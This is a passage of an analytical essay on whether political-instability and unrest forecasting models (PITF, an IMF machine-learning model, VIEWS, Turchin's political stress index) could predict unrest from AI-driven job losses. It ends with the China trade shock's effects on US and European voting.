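The Polity IV manual's main definition of factional competition no longer mentions violence. It refers to "parochial or ethnic-based political factions" that pursue their own agendas at the expense of common ones. In practice, though, unrest can still lead coders to label a country factional. The Center dates the start of an earlier factional period in the United States, which ended in 1974, to mass demonstrations against President Lyndon Johnson in Los Angeles in June 1967. This is a serious problem for forecasting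 unrest over AI. If large protests against layoffs led to a factional label, the model would be using unrest to predict instability and could not forecast the protests themselves.

Hindsight may be a bigger worry. Marshall, who helped build both the model and the Polity data, reviewed past cases of factionalism with Cole over six years. They found that nearly two-thirds of factional periods led to an onset of instability. But they also counted as factional the years when a state's central authority had collapsed, and PITF counts such a collapse as instability, so part of the relationship holds by definition. They also knew how each case had ended, and a coder who knows that a civil war broke out in 1991 may well see more bitterness in the politics of 1989.

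The Center for Systemic Peace's *Research and Development* page reports that rechecking 74 countries, most of which had been through factional periods, increased the coders' confidence in the "factional" label. But a recheck that concentrates on countries already labeled factional is poorly suited to finding the cases that would weaken the result, which are equally polarized countries that stayed stable and never got the label. A better test would have coders rate each country using only newspapers published up to the date being rated.

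### Institutions and economics

Goldstone and colleagues found that none of the many economic variables they tested was significant once they had accounted for the four predictors. These variables included national income per person, economic growth over one year and over five, inflation, trade, foreign investment and the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of income inequality. They concluded that political institutions predict instability better than economic conditions do, and urged other researchers to shift their attention to institutions.

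Their published list does not include unemployment, layoffs, wages or automation. Its only item about work is the share of the labor force employed in agriculture. The list is only a selection, so the researchers may have tried unemployment and left it out, but nothing in the article shows that job loss failed as a predictor. Economic growth is a poor substitute for unemployment in the case of AI. Output and employment fall together in an ordinary recession, but AI could raise output while reducing employment, and a model that used growth would then estimate a lower risk of instability.

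The case for institutions has some strength. The researchers compared the PITF model with the variables from a well-known model of civil war by James Fearon and David Laitin, which include income, population, mountainous terrain, oil exports and a simpler measure of regime type. On the same data, the PITF model identified 82% of onsets and Fearon and Laitin's variables identified 71%. The researchers also tried many other combinations of variables, and neural networks that could have picked up complicated interactions, but none did substantially better. To judge which countries are at risk two years ahead, it is probably better to look at their politics before their growth rates.

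But the model still reflects economic conditions indirectly, because infant mortality is high where people are poor and public services are bad. In their conclusion, Goldstone and colleagues list "high income" among the factors linked to stability, although it is not one of the four predictors. In the rival model, which does not include infant mortality, income is a strong predictor. A country at the 25th percentile of income had about seven times the odds of one at the 75th. Income adds nothing to the PITF model, probably because infant mortality already carries much of the same information.

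A variable can cause instability without improving a forecast of it. Suppose that recessions raise the chance of factional politics from 10% to 30%, and that factional politics raises the chance of an onset of instability from 1% to 10%. A recession then nearly doubles the overall risk, from 1.9% to 3.7%. But with or without a recession, the risk is 10% in factional countries and 1% in the others. A researcher who already knows which countries are factional gains nothing by adding recessions to the model, and could wrongly conclude that they don't matter. If AI job losses destabilize a rich democracy, they may well do so by polarizing its politics first, and this kind of test would miss that effect.

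The model uses conditions from two years earlier, so it would also miss later causes, such as a bank collapse or a wave of layoffs six months before a revolt. Goldstone lists economic crises, assassinations and rigged elections among the events that can set off conflict in an unstable country, and he regards such triggers as unpredictable. On this view, the four predictors measure how vulnerable a country is to conflict rather than the events that trigger it. The researchers reran the analysis with data from one year before each onset, which made the model slightly more accurate, but yearly figures still can't capture a shock in the final months.

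A good predictor is also easily mistaken for a cause. Goldstone and colleagues acknowledge that prediction is not explanation, but they suggest that governments could reduce risk by reforming their institutions, which would work only if institutions are a cause of instability. They may be right, but factionalism could equally be a symptom of another problem, such as a region's decline or a group's loss of status. Reforms that didn't address that problem might then achieve little.

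## Whether larger models and later years change the result

The PITF model used four predictors, and its data ended in 2003. Since then, researchers have tried models with hundreds of variables, including unemployment, and have tested older models on events that happened after those models were built. The results are mostly discouraging for forecasting unrest over AI.

### A model that includes unemployment

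*Forecasting Social Unrest* (2021), by IMF economists Chris Redl and Sandile Hlatshwayo, comes closest to a model for this purpose. It uses machine learning to estimate the chance of unrest in the following year in 125 countries between 1996 and 2020. The model draws its measure of unrest from the IMF's newspaper-based index and uses more than 340 indicators of each country's economy, society and politics, including overall and youth unemployment rates.

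The model's balanced accuracy was 66%. Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on unrest years and its accuracy on quiet years. A model that always predicted calm would get every quiet year right and every unrest year wrong, so it would score 50%, the same as a coin flip. A score of 66% is about a third of the way from chance to a perfect score.

The IMF dataset has roughly 580 confirmed events in 130 countries over 35 years, or about one for every eight country-years. If unrest follows in 120 of 1,000 country-years, and the model correctly classifies about 66% of both the unrest cases and the quiet ones, it flags 79 of the 120 unrest cases but also 299 of the 880 quiet ones, so 21% of its alarms are correct. An alarm would raise the estimated chance of unrest from 12% to 21%, and no alarm would lower it to about 7%. That could help an investor with money in 50 countries, but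 it is weak grounds for telling a single government to expect riots.

By the same measure, the PITF model scored 83% in its test on 1995 to 2004. But its task was easier because it had to separate fragile countries from stable ones, and these differences change slowly. The IMF index compares each country mainly with its own past, so Redl and Hlatshwayo's model had to predict the year in which protest would rise sharply.

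To see what drove the forecasts, Redl and Hlatshwayo used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing the credit for a joint result. Suppose a model's average predicted risk is 12%. The prediction rises to 20% if the only information added is that a country already has unrest, to 16% if it is only that food prices are rising fast, and to 30% with both. Current unrest adds 8 points if it is added first and 14 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is the average, 11. Food prices add 4 or 10 points, so their value is 7. The two values sum to the whole rise of 18 points.

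The main drivers of the model's predictions were high current unrest, food price inflation and the spread of mobile phones. Redl and Hlatshwayo do not name unemployment among them. This is stronger evidence against unemployment as a predictor than its absence from the PITF model, because here unemployment was among the candidate indicators. It still doesn't show that job loss has no effect. Shapley values divide credit among indicators that carry similar information, so unemployment, youth unemployment and economic growth may each get less credit than they would alone. Shapley values also describe what a model relies on, not what causes unrest. In many poor countries, the official unemployment rate is also a bad measure of hardship, because people who can't afford to be idle after losing a job take work such as selling fruit by the road.

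Mobile phone ownership may predict unrest because phones help people organize protests or help reporters find out about them. But ownership rose almost everywhere between 1996 and 2020, so in the model it may partly have stood in for the year. Once nearly everyone has a phone, ownership will do little to distinguish one country from another.

### Three variables or eleven

In *Explainable models for forecasting the emergence of political instability* (2021), Baillie, Howe and colleagues looked for the fewest variables that could forecast PITF's instability events. Their data covered 176 countries from 1976 to 2017, with 109 onsets in 5,421 country-years, a base rate of 2.0%. They started with the variable that worked best on its own, then added one at a time until the forecasts stopped improving by a statistically significant amount. They ended up with three variables: regime type, infant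 mortality, and the number of years since the country's last period of instability.

They scored the models by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly a model's average precision as its cutoff is lowered to catch more onsets. A perfect model scores 1, and guessing scores about the base rate, here 0.02. For forecasts one year ahead, regime type alone scored 0.055. Adding infant mortality raised the score to 0.093, and then adding years of stability raised it to 0.108. The final model scored about five times as high as guessing, though most of its alarms would still have been false.

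More variables did not improve the forecasts. Baillie and colleagues also tried lasso regression, which starts with every candidate variable and drops those that contribute little. It kept 11 on average, and the set changed each time they ran it. On forecasts for 2000 to 2015, years they had not used to choose the variables, lasso scored 0.038 one year ahead, against 0.078 for the three-variable model. Two years ahead, both scored 0.084. With so few onsets in the data, lasso was probably fitting some coincidences.

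The article describes its three predictors as macroeconomic, but only infant mortality is much of an indicator of living standards. National income per person was among the best predictors on its own but, as in the PITF model, added little once infant mortality was included. Unemployment was probably never tested, because a candidate variable needed data for at least 85% of country-years since 1950, and the International Labour Organization's standard cross-country estimates start in 1991.

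Baillie and colleagues also used their model to estimate how a country's risk of instability would differ under another kind of government. For the Central African Republic, a factional democracy in 2002, they estimated a 30% risk of instability within two years, compared with 3% if it had been a full democracy. Such comparisons are trustworthy only if the data contain countries similar to the imagined one, and the researchers point out that their data contain no high-income factional democracies. If mass job loss from AI made a rich democracy factional, the data would therefore contain no similar country. The fourteenfold rise in the odds used earlier for Canada is based on what happened in much poorer countries.

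### Accuracy in later years

The three-variable model did worse after 2000, with its one-year score falling from 0.108 for 1975–1999 to 0.078 for 2000–2015. Baillie and colleagues regard this as reassuring because the new score lies within the 95% confidence interval for the earlier period, 0.04 to 0.18. But that test is lenient, since a score half the earlier one would also have passed. The model also tended to predict too many onsets in the riskiest countries. Baillie and colleagues suggest that this is because instability has been declining since the late 1960s, so a model trained on earlier years overpredicts it.

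The PITF model has a similar problem. In *The Future is a Moving Target*, Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019) reassessed it over different periods and found that its predictive power varied substantially. Its predictive power was highest from 1995 to 2004, the years Goldstone and colleagues had used to test it, and relatively poor in the more recent period. The model's best-known result, 18 of 21 onsets flagged in advance, therefore comes from its best decade. Goldstone and colleagues had good reason to test it on the latest years they had, but readers who took that result as typical would have expected too much of the model.

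Bowlsby and colleagues found that the Arab uprisings that began in late 2010 do not explain the whole decline. The uprisings were an obvious possible cause because they broke out in autocracies, and the model rates full autocracies as the regimes least likely to become unstable. If they had explained all of the decline, one could perhaps have treated them as a single surprise and kept trusting the model elsewhere.

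Bowlsby and colleagues found similar problems in two other models. One, by Chenoweth and Jay Ulfelder, predicts nonviolent uprisings, which are closer than civil war to what AI layoffs might plausibly cause. The other, by Håvard Hegre and colleagues, predicts whether armed conflicts will begin or continue, and Hegre's team had used it to forecast as far ahead as 2050. Bowlsby and colleagues concluded that the causes of instability change over time and that a successful forecast is weak evidence for the theory behind it. The second conclusion applies to Goldstone's argument that institutions matter more than economics, which relied heavily on the accuracy of the model's predictions.

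If the drivers change, one remedy is to train a model only on recent years. Baillie and colleagues found that data older than 16 or 17 years did not improve their forecasts. But at the average rate in their data, 17 years contain only about 44 onsets worldwide. That is too few, and the older cases a forecaster could add may no longer apply. It can also be hard to keep a model running. The data on state-led discrimination, one of the PITF model's four inputs, have not been updated since 2009.

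### Whether models beat last year's numbers

The most developed public system is VIEWS, the Violence and Impacts Early-Warning System, run by the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University. It predicts how many people will die in armed conflicts that involve a government, for each month up to three years ahead. According to PRIO's *VIEWS-PIN* (2026), the British, German and Canadian governments use its forecasts, and its many inputs include women's participation in the labor force. According to ReliefWeb's *AI model warns of deadliest conflict zones in 2026*, VIEWS projected the most battle deaths for that year in Ukraine, Palestine and Israel, Sudan, Pakistan and Nigeria, all of which already had serious armed conflicts.

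The VIEWS team has twice invited other researchers to compete at forecasting these deaths. In the first, entrants predicted changes in the number of deaths, and most did worse than a rule that always predicted no change. Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2025) write in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* that even very sophisticated models failed to predict outbreaks in previously peaceful places.

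In the second competition, 13 teams had to give a probability for each possible number of deaths. An expected toll of one death alone does not distinguish one certain death from a 1% chance of 100. The main score measures how far the predicted probabilities are from what happened, so lower is better. For example, a forecast with a 90% chance of no deaths and a 10% chance of 101 scores about 1 if nobody dies and about 82 if 101 people do.

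Hegre and colleagues also scored some very simple rules on the years 2018 to 2023, to give the teams something to beat:

| Rule for each country | Average score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Nobody will die | 56.8 |
| The last known month will repeat | 158.2 |
| Each of the last 12 months is equally likely to repeat | 49.4 |
| Any month from any country in the past 20 years is equally likely | 56.2 |

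The second rule did badly mainly because of 2023, when it scored 679. The likely reason is Ethiopia. A very deadly war was still going on there in October 2022, the last month of data for the 2023 forecasts, but it ended with a truce in November. Using 12 months of data instead of one makes a forecast less dependent on a single unusually deadly month.

The real test covered July 2024 to June 2025, and the teams submitted their forecasts before that period. As of February 2025, PRIO reported that the 12-month rule, which assumes the past year will repeat, was ahead of every research team's model for both whole countries and small areas within them. Two of the teams' country models were close behind, and several months of the test remained.

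Models did better in other comparisons. *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025) tested a neural network called HydraNet and the 2020 version of VIEWS against a no-change rule, and both models substantially outperformed the rule on most measures. The paper's main measure, average precision, reflects how well a model ranks places by their risk of violence, while the competition's score reflects how accurately it predicts the number of deaths, so a model can do well on the first and poorly on the second. HydraNet used only the record of past violence, but it had higher average precision than VIEWS, which also used political and economic variables. This suggests that a forecaster can do very well without those variables, though it doesn't prove they are useless, because HydraNet may simply be the better algorithm.

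### New unrest in calm countries

A model that relies on recent violence or protest will usually be right, because most countries stay as they are. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025) counted 77 countries with at least one conflict death between August 2024 and July 2025. Even though that was a year of major wars, the other 60% of countries had none. Across the VIEWS data, 87% of country-months have no deaths. A model can therefore score well while missing nearly every case in which a peaceful country stops being peaceful, and unrest over AI in a rich democracy could well be one of those cases.

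If a country has had no conflict deaths in the past year, the 12-month rule puts the chance of a death next month at zero, whether unemployment is 3% or 30%. Redl and Hlatshwayo's model could produce different forecasts for those two rates, since unemployment is one of its inputs. But its estimate of unemployment's effect is based on the recessions and crises of 1996 to 2020, and a low level of current unrest would lower its forecast. If riots then broke out, its forecast for the following year would rise. The model might predict quite well whether riots would continue, but a government would want the warning before they started.

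Hegre and colleagues recognize this problem and argue that forecasting probabilities helps, because it can draw attention to a small but alarming risk of large-scale violence where a single predicted value would round to zero. A forecast about AI should take this form too, but a calm country's recent history contains no disasters from which to estimate the probability. Like the PITF dataset, VIEWS would miss most of what the warnings about AI describe, because it counts only deaths in armed conflict.

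## Forecasting unrest from a surplus of educated elites

Structural-demographic theory centers on wages and careers, while the models described so far ignore jobs or give them little weight. Jack Goldstone proposed the theory in 1991, long before the PITF model. Peter Turchin, an ecologist who turned to the mathematical study of history, has developed it since.

*The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade* (Turchin and Korotayev, 2020) compares revolutions to earthquakes. Researchers can measure the pressure that builds over decades, but the trigger that releases it, such as a police killing, is nearly impossible to predict. The pressure has three sources: ordinary people fall behind as the economy grows, too many people compete for elite positions, and the state goes into debt and loses the public's trust.

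Turchin considers the second source, which he calls elite overproduction, the most important. In his view, poor and angry people rarely bring down a government by themselves, because they lack leaders and organization. Ambitious people who did not get the careers they expected, whom he calls counter-elites, can provide both. If he is right, AI could be more dangerous than industrial robots, because it threatens the jobs of lawyers, analysts and programmers.

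### The political stress index

Turchin's index multiplies three numbers:

political stress = mass mobilization potential × elite mobilization potential × state fiscal distress

Each of the three is also a product:

- Mass mobilization potential = (1 ÷ relative wage) × (share of people living in cities) × (share of people aged 20 to 29). The relative wage is a worker's wage divided by GDP per person.
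- Elite mobilization potential = (1 ÷ relative elite income) × (number of elites ÷ number of government jobs). Relative elite income is the average elite income divided by GDP per person.
- State fiscal distress = (national debt ÷ GDP) × (share of people who distrust the government).

Most of these inputs come from official statistics or polls, but the model calculates the two about elites. It assumes that elites divide among themselves everything that workers don't receive:

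relative elite income = (1 − workers' share of GDP) ÷ (elites as a share of the population)

It also assumes that the number of elites grows whenever the relative wage is below a certain level, because low wages leave a larger surplus for people to get rich on.

The table starts with a hypothetical country where workers receive half of GDP and the relative wage is 1. Elites make up 5% of the population, and the number of government jobs equals 8% of the population. The table then adds one change at a time, keeping GDP, cities, youth, debt and distrust constant.

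| | 1 ÷ relative wage | 1 ÷ relative elite income | Elites per government job | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 0.100 | 0.63 | 100 |
| Wages fall by a fifth | 1.25 | 0.083 | 0.63 | 104 |
| Government jobs also fall by a fifth | 1.25 | 0.083 | 0.78 | 130 |
| Elites also grow to 6% of the population | 1.25 | 0.100 | 0.94 | 188 |

The pay cut alone barely changes the index, because the money that workers lose goes to the elites, who become richer and therefore, according to the formula, less inclined to fight one another. If workers had started with 60% of GDP, the same cut would have lowered the index by 4%. The number of elites has a much larger effect, because adding elites both reduces each member's income and increases competition for each post. The index therefore depends heavily on the assumed rate at which low wages create new elites.

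### The forecast for 2020

In 2010, Turchin wrote in *Nature* that the United States and Western Europe were likely to see "growing instability" over the next decade. Violent unrest had been declining for 25 to 40 years, depending on the country, so extending the trend would have meant predicting more calm.

Turchin and Korotayev checked the forecast against the Cross-National Time-Series archive, counting anti-government demonstrations of at least 100 people and riots of more than 100. In the United States, both became roughly ten times as frequent after 2010. Britain followed the same pattern, and unrest also rose in France, Italy and Spain. They concluded that the forecast was accurate.

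The forecast was right about the direction, but it set no threshold, so any clear rise would have counted as a success, and unrest in 2010 was so low that it had little room to fall. Most of the rise was in peaceful protest. American demonstrations were five times as frequent as riots after 2010, while riots had dominated in the late 1960s. Turchin and Korotayev left out revolutions, purges and major government crises because these are too rare in established democracies to show a trend. PITF lists no episode in the United States or France during the decade the forecast covered, so the forecast succeeded for unrest but not for political instability as PITF defines it.

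Better newspaper coverage could explain part of the increase. Turchin and Korotayev compared the archive's data on American riots with a separate database and found similar broad trends, but the comparison ends in 2010, just before the rise they wanted to confirm.

A rival explanation is that all five countries suffered the same shock. Their earlier peaks of unrest came at different times, yet after 2010 their paths were "remarkably similar". Slow pressures that differ from country to country would be unlikely to produce that similarity, but the 2008 financial crisis and the budget cuts that followed could have, as could the spread of smartphones. Turchin could reply that the crisis only triggered unrest in countries that the slow pressures had already made vulnerable. Deciding between these explanations would require checking whether a rich country with a low stress index stayed calm through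 the same crisis. The assessment includes no such country, and full models existed only for the United States and Britain.

Turchin's earlier work suggests an even simpler forecasting method. It found that American violence also peaks about every 50 years, around 1870, 1920 and 1970, which would put the next peak around 2020. Turchin and Korotayev left this cycle out of the index and advise against forecasting by counting years. But counting years alone would have produced the same forecast, and a single decade isn't enough to show which method was better.

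A fairer test is under way in Japan. Orlandi and Turchin (2025), in *A Structural-Demographic Analysis of Japan*, calculate a stress index from the 1990s onward, project it to 2050 under several policy scenarios, and plan to check the results in ten years. Publishing the projections first makes it harder to redefine success later, but governments deciding how to respond to AI will not know how the projections did until about 2035.

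### Aging instead of elites

In *Using AI to model future societal instability* (2025), Zeng, Blank and Schroeder expect instability to come from government budgets rather than from elites. By instability they mean growing tension or a major change of political direction, with or without riots. They compare the United States, Sweden, India and China. China's working-age share (people aged 15 to 64) is projected to fall by about 15 percentage points between 2010 and 2050, leaving fewer taxpayers to fund pensions and health care. The projected fall is at most about four points in the United States and about two in Sweden and India. They predict a fiscal crisis in China, a need for higher taxes in India, and stability in Sweden. They think the United States will probably be stable too, because foreigners want to hold dollars and so will keep lending to it, but that it may struggle to agree on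 how to pay for Social Security, its public pension system.

The researchers simply divided each government's revenue by its spending and extended the last three years of data in a straight line to 2050. Those years were calm, so the lines are nearly flat and show no crisis, even in China. The researchers' prediction of a crisis comes from their reasoning about aging, which the projections don't include.

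In December 2023 they also gave the data to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and asked it once to predict revenue and spending. They write that its answer overlaps with theirs, but its figures give that claim weaker support. For China, Claude predicted that revenue would fall from 26% of GDP to 23% and spending from 35% to 31%, so the deficit would shrink from nine points to eight, which does not suggest a fiscal crisis. Claude also described India's working-age share as rising, although the researchers' own data show it falling slightly. A single answer cannot test a forecast, and Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can see how the chatbot reached it. They suggest using AI to compare their model with Turchin's, but leave that for later work.

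More usefully, Zeng and colleagues object that high-status groups with low incomes have existed for a long time without causing instability. China is also a hard case for Turchin's theory. Its share of people with higher education is rising steeply, so the theory should predict even more trouble there than in the United States. But Zeng and colleagues accept that automation, combined with a surplus of degrees, could eliminate middle-class jobs and lead to a "dramatic political shift".

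AI job losses would also affect government budgets in a way their model can't capture. A 40-year-old accountant who loses her job to AI is still of working age, but she pays less tax and may need benefits. Whether the state ends up poorer would depend on how much AI adds to output and whether it taxes the profits.

### Displaced graduates

In *When A.I. Comes for the Elites*, written after the release of ChatGPT, Turchin applies the theory to AI and predicts "a huge destabilizing shock" over roughly a decade. He considers new law graduates the greatest danger. Lawyers know how to organize and often go into politics, and Robespierre, Lenin and Castro all trained as lawyers. The United States had 1.5 lawyers per 1,000 people in 1970 and 4 by 2010. Starting salaries for law graduates have split into two groups, with about half near $60,000, a quarter near $190,000 and almost none in between.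 Turchin also cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could automate 44% of legal work, which measures exposure rather than job losses.

American Bar Association figures cited by Low (2026) show the highest employment rate on record for law graduates. In *Young people should be optimistic about AI*, Burgess (2026) cites an estimate by *The Economist* that AI has created more American jobs than it has destroyed. But law school applications have risen by nearly 40% over two years. If AI takes over junior legal work before these students graduate, Turchin's surplus of educated elites could still appear.

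In *There Is No Surplus Elite in America*, the political scientist Yascha Mounk rejects the claim that the United States already has a surplus of educated elites. He points out that only about 5% of recent graduates are unemployed and that graduates are no more likely to be underemployed (working in jobs that don't need a degree) than they were three decades ago. But the RAND researcher Timothy Heath reports in *Could Artificial General Intelligence Adoption Start a Civil War in America?* (Small Wars Journal, 2025) that over half of graduates are underemployed even ten years after leaving college. They could both be correct, since underemployment can be high without having risen, but if it hasn't risen, it doesn't explain well why unrest has.

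Mounk also objects that Turchin keeps changing the definition of an elite, sometimes using income and sometimes high office, and quotes the political scientist Francis Fukuyama, who found that it ranged from the top 1% of earners to any professional with a degree. By the first definition the United States has about 3 million elites, and by the second it could have tens of millions. A forecaster who can choose between such different definitions can find elite overproduction almost anywhere. Mounk adds that in Turchin's own data on four northern states, riots and similar events peaked around 1825 to 1835 and then declined, while the model would predict a rise in the 1850s and 1860s.

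Even so, Mounk accepts that graduates with no prospects can destabilize a country. He cites South Korea, where law schools in 1960 produced about 18 times as many graduates as the profession could absorb. He credits the idea to the political scientist Samuel Huntington, who described how education can raise expectations faster than an economy can meet them. Mounk and Turchin therefore disagree mostly about whether American graduates lack prospects now. Even if Mounk is right that they don't, AI could leave them without prospects later.

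A surplus of graduates does not always lead to revolt. The historian Steven Mintz recalls an economist's 1976 warning that American universities were training far more PhDs than they could employ. The universities continued to do so, and no revolution has followed in the half century since. Mintz (2026), in *Elite Overproduction and the Future of the Humanities*, argues that the number of educated people has historically mattered less than whether institutions could absorb them. That would make the speed of displacement important. A historian who can't become a professor can retrain as a lawyer or a consultant, but not if AI is doing those jobs as well.

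AI may also divide the elite. In *The End Of Upward Mobility*, an essay with Nils Gilman, Milanović (2026) estimates that about 3% of Americans are in the top tenth for both wages and income from capital. A senior partner who lost salary to AI could still gain overall if a large share portfolio rose in value, while a new graduate with student debt would lose the salary and have no such assets.

Turchin's formula does not capture this division. If a law firm replaces half its associates with AI and the partners keep the savings, average elite income rises and the stress index falls. The associates' lost jobs don't affect the index, because it counts only government posts. A decline in the number of people in their twenties would lower the index further, and Turchin has acknowledged that the latest American youth bulge peaked in the late 2010s, though he does not consider it the most important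 driver of instability. The theory's verbal account therefore covers displaced graduates much better than its equation does. A forecaster could replace average elite income with the median graduate's income, or count professional jobs of all kinds, but nobody has tested those versions against past unrest.

### From an index to a probability

If a better index rose from 100 to 188 because of AI, a forecaster would need to know how often countries at each level had riots, coups or civil wars, and how often they had none, to turn that rise into a probability. Turchin and Korotayev list 21 studies of historical crises, from the Roman Republic to the Arab Spring, but two are broad overviews and two cover the contemporary United States and Britain. They also write that each country needs its own version of the model, so a score of 188 may not mean the same thing in two different countries.

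Heath gives no probability of unrest for the AI case. The closest figure, which Heath attributes to Turchin and Goldstone, is that about 75% of past societies with both falling living standards and too many elites suffered a civil war, revolution or similar collapse. That rate could be too high, because crises leave more records than quiet periods do. If historians knew of 20 such societies and 15 collapsed, the rate would be 75%, but if they had overlooked 20 others that stayed calm, the true rate would be 38%. The figure also has no time limit, and it doesn't show how much AI would add to the risk, since Turchin believes the United States already met both conditions before AI.

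Turchin does not claim that the theory can predict how a crisis will end, which is what a government would most want to know. *How Do Societies End "End Times"?* (Turchin, 2025) compares a society entering a crisis to a ball rolling down a narrow valley that opens out at the bottom, with exits ranging from mild to catastrophic. In an interview with The Great Simplification (2025), Turchin said that even one person in the right or wrong place could tip the United States toward civil war or reform.

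Turchin's recent warnings about France have the same weakness. He told *Le Figaro* in June 2026 that France had all the ingredients for a major crisis, according to *Work on Elite Dynamics and Inequality* on his website. After violence in Paris that October, an editorial in *Le Point* credited him with understanding its causes. But the warning's headline gave no date and did not define a crisis. France had already had the Yellow Vest riots in 2018 and large pension protests in 2023, so a prediction of serious unrest there with no deadline would probably come true before long, whether or not AI contributed.

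## What the China trade shock did to voting

The China trade shock was the rapid growth of Chinese manufacturing exports in the 2000s. China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001 after years of market reform, and its share of world manufacturing exports rose from 4.8% in 2000 to 15.1% in 2010. American areas that made competing goods lost factories and jobs. More of their residents stopped looking for work or drew government benefits, and house prices and tax revenues fell. Areas whose industries faced less Chinese competition avoided most of these losses, so researchers can compare the two groups.

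### Measuring exposure

Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020), in *Importing Political Polarization?*, studied the American political response. Their shift-share design combines each area's earlier mix of industries with the national growth of Chinese imports in each industry. The areas are commuting zones, groups of neighboring counties that form one local job market. The formula is:

exposure = sum over all industries of (industry's share of local jobs) × (increase in Chinese imports ÷ size of the US market)

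The size of the market is American producers' sales plus imports minus exports, all in 1991. The job shares date from 2000, so they can't reflect later layoffs caused by imports.

Suppose Americans buy $80 billion of furniture and $500 billion of processed food in the base year, and yearly imports from China then rise by $12 billion and $5 billion. The increases equal 15% and 1% of the two markets. Two invented areas both employ 20% of their workers in factories, but in different industries:

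| | Growth in Chinese imports (% of US market) | Share of jobs in Area A | Share of jobs in Area B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture | 15 | 5% | 1.5% |
| Food processing | 1 | 15% | 18.5% |
| Everything else | 0 | 80% | 80% |
| **Exposure (percentage points)** | | **0.90** | **0.41** |

Area A's exposure is 0.05 × 15 + 0.15 × 1 = 0.90. The two areas differ by 0.49 points, the same as the actual gap between congressional districts at the 75th and 25th percentiles of exposure. Autor and colleagues control for manufacturing's share of local jobs, so their estimates come from comparing areas like these two rather than factory towns with university cities.

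Like the indices of AI exposure, this formula leaves out layoffs. Area A would score 0.90 whether its furniture makers laid off half their workers or kept everyone by switching to luxury sofas. The results show how votes changed per point of exposure, so a forecaster can't simply plug in the number of workers displaced by AI.

American import figures are also flawed because they partly reflect American demand. In a housing boom, Americans buy more sofas from both Chinese and American factories, so imports and local jobs rise together and imports look less harmful than they are. To correct for this, Autor and colleagues use an instrumental variable, which here means a measure that predicts an area's exposure to Chinese imports but should affect its politics only through that exposure. To build it, they recalculate each area's exposure using China's sales to eight other rich countries, including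 Australia, Germany and Japan, and the area's job mix ten years earlier. They use this figure to predict the area's actual exposure, then relate only the predicted part to its voting.

Better Chinese factories raise sales of Chinese sofas in both the United States and Denmark, while an American housing boom doesn't make Danes buy more of them. The method would fail if something other than China's progress, such as a worldwide boom in demand for electronics, affected the same industries in all these countries at once.

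### Votes and seats in the United States

Autor and colleagues studied elections to the House of Representatives from 2002 to 2016 and the presidential elections of 2000, 2008 and 2016. Congressional districts often cut across counties, so for the House they used 3,772 areas, each the overlap of one county and one district. The presidential results cover 3,107 counties. The table shows how much more an outcome changed in a place at the 75th percentile of exposure than in one at the 25th, with intervals calculated from the published standard errors or t-statistics.

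| Outcome | Period | Difference (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of electing a Republican to the House | 2002–2010 | +11.8 | 0.2 to 23.4 |
| Chance of electing a conservative Republican | 2002–2016 | +13.2 | −1.8 to 28.1 |
| Republican share of the House vote | 2002–2010 | −0.5 | −6.3 to 5.2 |
| Turnout of registered voters | 2002–2010 | +2.6 | 0.7 to 4.4 |
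| Republican share of the presidential vote | 2000–2008 | +0.9 | 0.0 to 1.9 |
| Republican share of the presidential vote | 2000–2016 | +1.0 | 0.0 to 2.0 |

Exposed districts became much more likely to elect a Republican, although the Republican share of the House vote barely changed. This can happen if Republicans gain votes in competitive districts and lose them in safe Republican ones. Suppose they win one district with 70% and lose another with 48%. If they fall to 67% in the first and rise to 51% in the second, their average stays at 59% but they gain a seat. The estimates fit this pattern, but neither the estimated gain nor the estimated loss is precise.

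From 2010 on, conservative Republicans gained in exposed districts, mostly at the expense of moderate Democrats. Autor and colleagues judged each winner's ideology by who donated to the campaign. Up to 2010, donations from liberals rose about 35% more in the more exposed districts, and donations from conservatives about 23% more, with no clear change among moderates. Fox News, the conservative channel, gained about five percentage points of the cable news audience in those districts.

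The effect of Chinese imports on which party won House seats first appeared in the 2010 midterm election, which brought many supporters of the Tea Party, a conservative movement, into Congress. It lasted through 2016. Most of the import growth was over by 2008, but a study that ended that year would have found no effect on which party held a seat. Studies that cover only the first years after AI layoffs could miss political effects in the same way.

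The response also differed with a county's racial makeup. In counties where most voting-age residents were non-Hispanic white, exposure raised the chance of electing a conservative Republican. In the other counties, it raised the chance of electing a liberal Democrat by 21.5 percentage points by 2016 and lowered the chance of electing a moderate Democrat by almost as much. The result for these other counties is statistically stronger, but it comes from only 281 of the 3,772 pieces, and Autor and colleagues warn that splitting the data makes false positives more likely. If the pattern is real, similar economic losses pushed voters in opposite directions, and a forecaster would need to know more than the size of a shock to predict which politicians gain from it.

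Autor and colleagues call their evidence of a political realignment "strong though not definitive". That seems fair, because several of the main estimates are only marginally significant and the confidence intervals for the presidential estimates extend just below zero.

Even a one-point shift can decide a close election. In 2016, Donald Trump won Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania by less than a point each. In *A Note on the Effect of Rising Trade Exposure*, the same four economists calculated that if imports from China had grown half as much between 2000 and 2014, all three states would have voted for Hillary Clinton and she would have become president.

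The list of states was sensitive to the details of the calculation. The first version, released eight days after the election, also included North Carolina, according to the abstract reprinted by Lewis (2016) in *Where it was made*. Autor and colleagues had dropped that state by March 2017. The calculation also assumes that imports affected the 2016 election only through each area's own vote. But they also found that imports had already changed who sat in Congress, and those members may have influenced the race.

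### Western Europe and Brexit

In Western Europe, the radical right gained the most from the China trade shock. Colantone and Stanig (2017), in *The Trade Origins of Economic Nationalism*, examined 76 parliamentary elections in 15 countries between 1988 and 2007. They measured exposure in 198 regions as the growth in Chinese imports per worker over the two years before each election, and used Chinese exports to the United States as an instrument for it. They compared regions only within the same national election, so a scandal or recession that affected a whole country equally can't explain the results.

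Import growth was about €50 per worker higher in a region at the 75th percentile than in one at the 25th. That difference raised the radical right's vote share by about 0.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 0.2 to 1.2). These parties averaged only 5% of the vote at the time, so the effect is modest but not trivial. Voters in exposed regions also moved toward nationalist and right-wing parties more generally.

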